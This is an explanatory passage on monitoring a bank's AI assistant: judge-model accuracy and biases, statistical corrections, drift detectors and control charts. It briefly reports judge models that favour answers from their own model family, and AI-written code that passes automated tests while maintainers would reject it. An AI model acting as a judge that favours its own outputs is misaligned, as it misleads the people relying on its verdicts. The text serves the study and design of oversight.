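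In the earlier tests, the bank's policy judge had a correlation of 0.71 with staff verdicts. The team now replaces the judge's general question, whether the answer agrees with policy, with three yes-or-no questions: whether any figure differs from the current documents, whether a missing condition could mislead the customer, and whether the assistant refused to answer something that the documents answer. The judge flags the conversation if any reply is yes.

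Because the team used the old labels to revise the rubric, it tests the revised rubric on a new set of 100 failures and 100 sound conversations. The judge flags 80 of the failures, so its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, is 0.80. It leaves 97 of the sound conversations unflagged, so its specificity is 0.97. Its correlation with staff verdicts is now 0.78.

### How accurate judges are now

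On some tasks, recent judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), human reviewers checked 60 of GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether an AI agent had completed a step of an administrative task. They agreed with the judge in 112 of 120 reviews (93.3%), and with each other at the same rate. The verdicts were split evenly between passes and failures, so a judge could not have scored well by passing everything.

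At the bank, where the failure rate is 2%, a judge that never flags anything would agree with staff 98% of the time. The revised policy judge is far more useful, but it agrees with them only 96.7% of the time (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.97). *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, reports the same problem in a test of whether a judge could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. The judge called every description accurate, so it matched the human labels in 102 of 105 cases but missed all three inaccurate descriptions. For this reason, the bank reports sensitivity and specificity separately.

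Language models do worse as judges where experts rely on specialised knowledge. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked language models to make the same blinded comparisons of clinical answers as medical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the others. Their average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models also reported more extreme differences than the specialists.

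Experts also disagree with each other on hard questions. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 judge on pairs of research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, but the test had only ten pairs.

Even a judge that correlates highly with human evaluators can give biased scores. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, found that DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this exaggerated spread produced some of the correlation. An operator who only wants to rank two versions of a prompt might tolerate this bias, but it would distort the bank's measured failure rate.

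### Biases in judge models

A judge is biased if something irrelevant to quality changes its verdict. To test for this, Lukassen and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, then altered one feature and asked again. A judge may change its verdict by chance, so they subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent twice. If a judge changes 3 of 100 verdicts on an identical prompt and 15 of 100 after the alteration, the excess is 12 in 100. They called an excess a bias when they were confident it was above 5 in 100.

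A comparison of five language models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two from 2024 tested how biased they were as judges. Swapping the order of the answers, historically the best-known source of bias, produced an excess of at most 6 in the new judges, against 37 and 21 in the old ones. All five new judges still decided against the better answer too often when it contained padding, and an emotional tone or an invented citation could have the same effect. By contrast, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise found that most of the slightly older models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A single correction for length would therefore not suit every judge.

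Some of these effects may be smaller than they look. A language model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and a lack of clarity is a legitimate reason for a lower score. Distrusting an invented citation is not obviously a mistake either. The tests also used pairs of answers, whereas the bank's judge scores one at a time, so order is irrelevant, but tone and padding could still matter. The team can check by adding apologies and filler to the 200 correct answers from its earlier tests and counting how many the judge now flags.

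Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These were about as accurate as the judges of 2026 on the unaltered prompts, and the typical language model cost 37 times as much. But all eight had a position bias, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The probabilities can help identify unreliable verdicts. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9, but changes to the better answer's tone or citations overturned even confident verdicts.

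A judge may also favour models related to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. In *FrontierFinance*, a newer judge, Sonnet 4.6, favoured its own outputs enough that the benchmark left that model out of part of its analysis. The bank should therefore prefer a judge from a different family than its assistant, or at least compare a same-family judge with one from another family on human labels.

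### Repeated runs and panels of judges

Judges, like other language models, can give different outputs for the same input. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is, and setting it to 0 should remove most of the randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts flipped between runs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from the provider's servers, where small rounding differences can change the output.

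Newer judges are fairly consistent, though not on every task. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the five models from 2026 repeated 97% to 99.6% of their verdicts on questions with definite answers, and 91% to 98% on more open ones. Three of the seven models they tested do not let users set a temperature, so the bank may have to measure this variation rather than eliminate it.

Averaging several runs makes a judge's score more precise but does not correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge consistently erred in its own direction. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the judges' average severity by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

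Different judges often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. If k judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, so six such judges carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between Gemini models was similar, at 0.40, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Adding five open-weight judges, whose errors had little in common with those of the leading models, raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. In the clinical comparison, a panel of models did worse than its better members, and its average correlation with the specialists was −0.067.

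### When the judge changes

If a provider retires the judge's version or replaces it with a newer one, the bank's scores can change overnight even though the assistant is as good as before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had Mistral-Small 3.1 and its successor, 3.2, score the same research proposals. Of the proposals in the old judge's top 30%, 59% were not in the new judge's top 30%. The new judge also gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so a threshold that had separated good proposals from bad ones no longer worked.

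A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's models on four datasets. Only one step between consecutive judges, from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one, brought a robust improvement.

The bank can prepare by requesting a version of the judge that will not change and storing several hundred old conversations with their human labels. Before switching to a new version, it scores the stored conversations with both versions and compares each set of scores with the labels. It also rescores the conversations every week with the current judge. Their text never changes, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge, its rubric or the software around them. If these scores hold steady while scores for live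 conversations fall, the bank should look for the cause in the assistant or its customers.

### From flagged rate to failure rate

Suppose that the bank's judge flags 200 of the day's 4,000 sampled conversations, or 5%. Some of these flags are false, and the judge has missed some real failures, so 5% is not the failure rate. The flagged rate is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

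Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. The share of flags that are correct is this rate times the sensitivity, divided by the flagged rate, which gives 0.026 × 0.80 / 0.05, or about 42%. Of the 200 flagged conversations, about 83 are failures and 117 are sound. False flags outnumber correct ones, even though the judge clears 97% of sound conversations, because sound conversations far outnumber failures.

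*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models and gives it for the share of correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version for a failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether paired items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these values to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

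The bank's estimate of 2.6% is still above the true rate of 2%. With these error rates, the judge would flag about 182 conversations (4.5%) on an average day, but on this day it flagged 18 more. Dividing by 0.77 enlarges such chance differences. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates matters even more. If its specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the estimate would be 1.3%, and at 0.95 it would be zero.

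Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustment for small samples, the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n conversations, r is the estimated true rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled sound and failed conversations. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. With the bank's 100 sound conversations and 100 failures, this distance is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from zero to 6.9%, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes.

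Nearly all of this width comes from having only 100 sound conversations, too few to estimate the specificity precisely. With 1,000, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues derive how to divide a limited number of labels between sound and failed conversations. For the bank's values, the best split is about seven sound conversations to each failure, which would reduce the margin from 4.3 to 3.4 points with no extra labels.

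### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed another way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. Applied to a judge, prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average on all the traffic it has scored and adds its average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = average judge verdict on the traffic + average of (human label − judge verdict) on the labelled sample

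Each verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose staff label another 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. The judge flags 29 that are sound and misses 4 failures, so the average error is (4 − 29) / 1,000, or −2.5 percentage points. The estimate is 5% − 2.5% = 2.5%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale.

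*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives its variance, in simpler notation, as σ²(judge)/n + σ²(error)/m. Here σ²(judge) is the variance of the judge's verdicts over the n scored conversations, and σ²(error) is the variance of its errors over the m labelled ones. Scoring more traffic reduces only the first term. If the bank scored all 100,000 conversations instead of 4,000, the margin with 1,000 labels would shrink only from 1.29 to 1.13 points.

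The table below shows the margin of a 95% interval, in percentage points, for the bank's true failure rate of 2%. The judge has scored 4,000 conversations, and staff have labelled a separate random sample.

| Human labels | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.74 | ±2.99 | ±2.33 | ±1.50 |
| 1,000 | ±0.87 | ±1.66 | ±1.29 | ±0.77 |
| 4,000 | ±0.43 | ±1.10 | ±0.85 | ±0.40 |

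Four times as many labels halve the margin of the labels alone, but the corrected estimates improve more slowly because the uncertainty from the 4,000 judge verdicts remains. (With 250 labels, the sample contains only about five failures, so the top row is rough.)

The bank would do better to ignore the judge than to use either basic correction. The judge's errors are more common than the failures, and they add more noise than its verdicts remove. Lee and colleagues show when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone, assuming unlimited traffic. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the answers are failures and, by the same formula, about 98% when only 2% are. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough, although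 a judge did pass on an easier benchmark.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge a weight λ that depends on how informative it is:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the traffic − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. For the bank's judge and 1,000 labels, the best weight is about 0.28. It reduces the margin from 0.87 to 0.77 points, about as much as adding 270 labels would. A better judge would reduce the margin further. If the judge's specificity rose to 0.995, even ordinary PPI would have a margin of 0.73 points.

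A weak judge is still useful for finding failures. Staff who read flagged conversations find a failure in about 35% of them, compared with 2% of randomly chosen ones. (The earlier figure of 42% was based on the overestimated failure rate of 2.6%.) The judge also produces a score every day, while the bank might manage 1,000 careful labels only once a month.

Reusing last month's labels is risky, and the two corrections fail under different conditions. Suppose the failure rate rises to 5% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then flags 6.85% of conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 5%, but PPI subtracts last month's average error of 2.54 points and gives 4.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction partly for this reason. Chen and colleagues show that PPI is more precise when the labelled sample represents current traffic.

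If the judge changes, both corrections need new labels. Suppose an update raises the judge's sensitivity to 0.85 but lowers its specificity to 0.95. The judge then flags 6.6% of conversations, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old values gives a failure rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate.

A change to the assistant can have the same effect, because some models' mistakes are harder for a judge to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of labels can reverse which model appears better. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

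The bank's own labels have a related flaw because staff found many of the 100 failures through complaints. Failures that customers notice may be easier for the judge to detect, so the true sensitivity could be below 0.80. Random samples avoid this problem, but at a failure rate of 2% the bank has to label about 5,000 conversations to find 100 failures.

### Automated grading and human acceptance

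A grader can give the same result on every run and still measure something narrower than what people want. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this gap in programming. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check whether each fix works. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They did not know whether a change came from AI or a person.

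Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model whose changes maintainers approved 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the pass rate in the automated tests was still 24 percentage points higher, on average, than the maintainers' approval rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

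Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well. The tests seem to make the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid fix, less often. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests.

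The study doesn't show that AI agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap itself is well supported, but METR considers its evidence that the gap is widening to be weak.

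The bank would make an equivalent mistake if it judged answers only by whether they agree with policy. An answer can match every document and still be too confusing for the customer to act on. If staff labelled only factual accuracy, neither correction would reveal this problem, because both adjust the judge's scores towards whatever the labels measure. The bank counts unusable answers as failures, so its staff have to look for those too.

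The 68% baseline also shows that human labels contain errors, which neither correction accounts for. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. Small error rates matter when failures are rare. If the bank's staff catch every real failure but wrongly mark 1% of sound conversations as failures, they will report a failure rate of about 3% instead of 2%. A second reviewer can remove most of these errors with little extra work by rechecking only the conversations that the first reviewer marked as failures, about 30 in every 1,000.

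## Detecting a real change in one metric

If the bank finds 80 failures in Monday's sample of 4,000 conversations and 95 in Tuesday's, the assistant may not have got worse. Even if the failure rate stays at 2%, two days' counts will differ by 15 or more about a quarter of the time. An alarm has to detect a lasting rise without going off for differences like this one. How well it can do this depends partly on how the bank draws its sample.

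### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection (4% at the bank), so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all traffic. But the sample contains few conversations from small slices of traffic. If 1,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations concern mortgages, the sample contains only about 40 of them.

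A stratified sample takes a chosen number of conversations from each slice. The bank could take 400 mortgage conversations and 3,600 others. If 10% of mortgage conversations fail, compared with 1.92% of the rest, the sample contains about 40 + 69 = 109 failures. That is a rate of 2.7%, which is too high because mortgages make up 10% of the sample but 1% of traffic. To correct this, the bank weights each conversation by the number of conversations it represents, which is 1,000/400 = 2.5 for mortgages and 99,000/3,600 = 27.5 for the rest. The weighted total is 40 × 2.5 + 69 × 27.5, or about 2,000 failures in 100,000 conversations, which gives the correct rate of 2%.

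A risk-weighted sample over-represents conversations that look suspicious, such as those in which the customer asks for a human agent. Each sampled failure then counts 1/π times, where π is the conversation's probability of selection, so the trace has to record π. Suppose 10,000 suspicious conversations contain half of the day's 2,000 failures. If the bank samples 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 90,000, it finds about 222 failures, compared with 80 in a uniform sample of 4,000. But its estimate of the overall rate is no more precise, because each failure sampled from the other 90,000 counts 45 times. This design gives engineers more failures to study but doesn't help them detect a rise in the failure rate.

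*Who Drifted* combines stratification with two judges. A cheap judge scores every item, and an expensive one scores a sample. In simulations with a decline in one topic that the cheap judge could not see, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even with the expensive judge on 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it at the same sampling rates. (They also create more opportunities for false alarms, as any increase in the number of metrics does.)

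### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% by comparing two windows of n conversations each. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rise is real (the power).

The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). For an alarm at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

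n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the bank, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01², or about 3,800 conversations in each window, which the daily sample just covers. A smaller rise, to 2.5%, takes about 13,800 conversations per window, and a rise to 2.3% takes about 36,700, or more than nine days of samples.

A long reference window reduces the number of new conversations needed. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest detectable change when the baseline is known and only a change for the worse matters:

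δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change, and the z values are 1.64 for the bank's 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for its 80% chance of detection. Solving for n shows that detecting the rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 conversations.

Scoring errors further increase the number of conversations needed. With the bank's policy judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the same rise moves the share of flagged conversations only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Comparing two windows then takes about 12,400 conversations in each, or three days of samples. For simplicity, the alarm calculations that follow initially assume that the bank has a metric without errors.

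### Drift in inputs, outputs and quality

At the bank, the inputs drift when customers ask about different topics, the outputs drift when answers get longer or refusals become more frequent, and quality drifts when the failure rate changes. Operators can measure input and output drift without knowing the correct answers, so they often use it as a proxy for performance, as Naveed and colleagues note.

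Besides updates by the provider, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists edited prompts and updated documents as causes of change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds changes in tools, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests.

Input drift alone does not prove harm. Suppose that the shares of questions about accounts, cards and loans move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, while the failure rate for each topic stays the same. The overall failure rate can remain constant, rise or fall:

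| Failure rate for accounts / cards / loans | Overall rate before | Overall rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% / 2% / 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% / 2% / 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.35% |
| 3% / 1% / 1% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

In the second row, customers get more bad answers even though the assistant has not become worse at any topic. The bank can recognise this case by recalculating the new failure rate with the old topic shares. The old fee table, by contrast, caused more failures even though customers' questions stayed the same.

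Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that alarms should respond only to harmful shifts. Their method computes a lower confidence bound on the live error rate and an upper confidence bound on the reference error rate. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points and an upper bound of 2.1% on the reference rate, the bank would get an alarm once the lower bound on the live rate exceeded 2.6%.

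The method needs correct answers (labels) for at least some live cases, although these may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of labels needed. When there are too few labels even for this, input drift is still a good reason to have staff read some of the new questions.

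### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, summarises how far the shares of several groups have moved:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the bank's topics, accounts contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022, cards contribute nothing, and loans contribute (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041. The total is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The bank would therefore ignore the shift, even though the share of questions about loans has risen by half.

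These cut-offs have a weak basis because they ignore sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that the PSI expected by chance depends on the sample size and the number of groups. If nothing has changed, the PSI is approximately (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes of the two windows. With three topics and 4,000 conversations in each window, chance alone produces a PSI above 0.003 only 5% of the time, so 0.063 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. With ten topics and 100 conversations in each window, the average PSI is about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

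The bank can test whether the topics have really shifted by using the chi-squared values instead of the cut-offs. With large samples, however, this test detects almost any shift, including ones too small to matter. The bank still has to decide how large a shift is worth investigating, and the PSI doesn't show whether the shift affects answer quality.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a score over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits. Engineers usually place the limits three standard errors from the baseline. With a baseline failure rate of 2% and 4,000 scores a day, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 4,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so the upper limit is 2.66%. If daily rates follow a normal distribution and the underlying rate stays at 2%, the measured rate exceeds this limit about once in 740 days.

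The chart detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If the failure rate jumps to 3%, the first day's sample has about an 89% chance of crossing the limit. A rise to 2.3% affects 300 more customers a day, but each day's sample has only about a 6% chance of crossing the limit, so an alarm takes 16 days on average. Some operators need much wider limits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 commercial model endpoints from outside, required a jump of 12 standard deviations above a running mean because there was no record of the true changes.

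The chart is slow because it judges each day separately and ignores a run of slightly bad days. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the day's failure rate and k is an allowance that absorbs ordinary variation. Good days reduce the sum, but it cannot fall below zero, so a long good period does not delay a later alarm. The operator chooses k as half of the smallest shift worth detecting. With k at half a standard error (0.11 points) and the alarm limit at five standard errors (1.11 points), a rise to 2.3% might look like this:

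| Day | Failures in 4,000 | Failure rate | Rate − 2% − 0.11 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 78 | 1.95% | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 88 | 2.20% | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 96 | 2.40% | +0.29 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 90 | 2.25% | +0.14 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 98 | 2.45% | +0.34 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 84 | 2.10% | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 96 | 2.40% | +0.29 | 1.14 (alarm) |

No single day comes close to the chart's limit of 2.66%, but the CUSUM crosses its limit of 5 on the sixth day. The rise is about 1.36 standard errors and the allowance removes 0.5, so the CUSUM typically grows by about 0.86 a day and reaches its limit in roughly six days. It gives a false alarm about once every 930 days on average. The CUSUM usually takes two days to detect a jump to 3%, while the chart usually takes one, so it makes sense to run both.

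The CUSUM takes about 19 days on average to detect the rise to 2.3% when it uses the bank's real judge, compared with six days when it uses the error-free metric.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm in a single test planned in advance. If the bank compares every day's sample with a precisely measured baseline at this level, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Watching a dashboard and running a test whenever the line looks bad also raises the chance of a false alarm.

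Always-valid sequential tests keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level however often anyone checks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that treats evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed. In a simple version for the bank, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each sound conversation by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. At a failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so if the bank raises an alarm at 20, it can check after every conversation for as long as it likes.

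If the true rate is 3%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,350 conversations. But if it is 2.3%, these bets lose money on average, because they are sized for a larger change. Bets sized for 2.3% would reach 20 after about 13,700 conversations, or three and a half days. Since nobody knows the size of a change in advance, in practice the bet sizes are set using earlier data.

The delay of three and a half days is for a change that comes just as the test begins. During a quiet period, the gambler keeps losing. With fixed bets designed for a rate of 2.3%, 30 quiet days leave so little wealth that a rise to that rate takes another 32 days to trigger the alarm. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them reaches its limit. The reset to zero in the CUSUM serves the same purpose. This weakens the guarantee, which then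 covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

Operators also change the system while they monitor it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that earlier always-valid monitors of error rates cover only one fixed model. It proposes a protocol that keeps the always-valid guarantee when operators update a retrieval-based service, provided they meet conditions that others can audit later.

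### Weekends, shared causes and the reference window

Regular cycles can set off a detector even when the assistant is working as usual. Suppose the bank's failure rate is 1.84% on weekdays and 2.4% at weekends, when customers ask harder questions. The weekly average is still 2%. A normal weekend adds 0.58 points to the CUSUM, which the following weekdays remove, but a four-day holiday adds 1.16 points and triggers an alarm. An always-valid test would not solve this, because the rate really is above 2% on those days. The bank needs one baseline for weekdays and another for weekends and holidays.

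The formulas also assume that conversations fail independently. Xie argues that a deployed model's scores depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers and the context keeps changing. At the bank, a handover tool that breaks for one afternoon can cause dozens of related failures. Suppose the daily failure rate in a normal month has a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points instead of the theoretical 0.22. The chart's limit of 2.66% is then only 2.2 standard deviations above the baseline, and false alarms occur about every 74 days instead of every 740. The bank should therefore base its limits on the day-to-day variation it has observed.

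A short reference window makes the baseline unreliable. With seven days of samples, the estimated baseline has about a 9% chance of being at least 0.11 points too low. An error of 0.11 points cancels the CUSUM's allowance, and false alarms would then come about every 38 days instead of every 930. With 30 days of samples, the chance of an error that large is about 0.3%. But a longer window is more likely to include an old fault or an earlier version of the system, and a fault in the reference window makes bad performance look normal. Staff should check a labelled sample from the window before using it. After a deliberate change, such as a new model, the bank has to collect a new baseline, and its detectors are weak until it does.

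### Tests of detectors on language-model outputs

*Who Drifted* compared three detectors on streams of 1,200 items in which a judge model repeatedly rescored a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled. After item 300, the judge was either replaced with a more lenient version or given stricter instructions. Each detector tested for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. The first was a z-test, repeated on a rolling window at the 5% level after every new score. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with its limit set using 60 additional streams without drift. The third was a betting test. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a dataset of assistant responses and the second is for a dataset of summaries.

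| Detector | False alarms without drift | Detected the lenient judge | Detected the stricter judge | Median delay for the stricter judge, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 138 / 72 |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 530 / 248 |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 370 / 205 |

The z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams from the first dataset and 10 of 60 from the second, so its apparent speed is misleading. The betting test was the quicker of the two tests that controlled false alarms. These results concern changes in the judge, which affect every item. When quality really declined in one topic, a similar betting test that used the expensive judge on 30% of items detected the decline in 41 of 60 cases in the first dataset and 56 of 60 in the second.

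Richter and colleagues obtained similar results for toxic language. They further trained three open models to undo their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. Their test compared the toxicity scores of each altered version with those of the original. Within 2,000 outputs, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of trials, and it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between unchanged models. Because a harmless update also changes a model's outputs, they added a tolerance that lets the operator ignore differences up to a chosen size.

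Detectors do much worse within a single conversation. Şenol had three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, keep track of budgets and inventories over 100 turns. When the models had to work from the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1 within about 20 turns. Metrics that need no correct answer showed little of this decline. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question several times, the similarity of its reasoning texts rose from 0.94 to 0.98, while agreement between its answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. The detectors also couldn't form a clean baseline, because the decline began in the first turns.

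Şenol then prevented the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn, and made the questions harder partway through. A CUSUM on a moving average of accuracy detected only 6 of 18 such changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns. This was partly due to the detector's design, since it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A redesigned version caught 14 of 18 for Llama but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change.

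Most of the remaining difficulty came from a lack of data. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 0.80, one conversation was enough to detect a drop of about 0.5 with 80% probability. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. The bank pools 4,000 conversations a day, so lack of data is less of a problem there, but a slice with 40 conversations a day has a similar shortage.

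Detecting a change within one answer is even harder. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tried to find the token (a word or part of a word) at which a model starts to invent content. In theory, no detector can have an average delay much below ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D measures how much evidence each token provides. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only ln 10 / D tokens to this minimum. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those.

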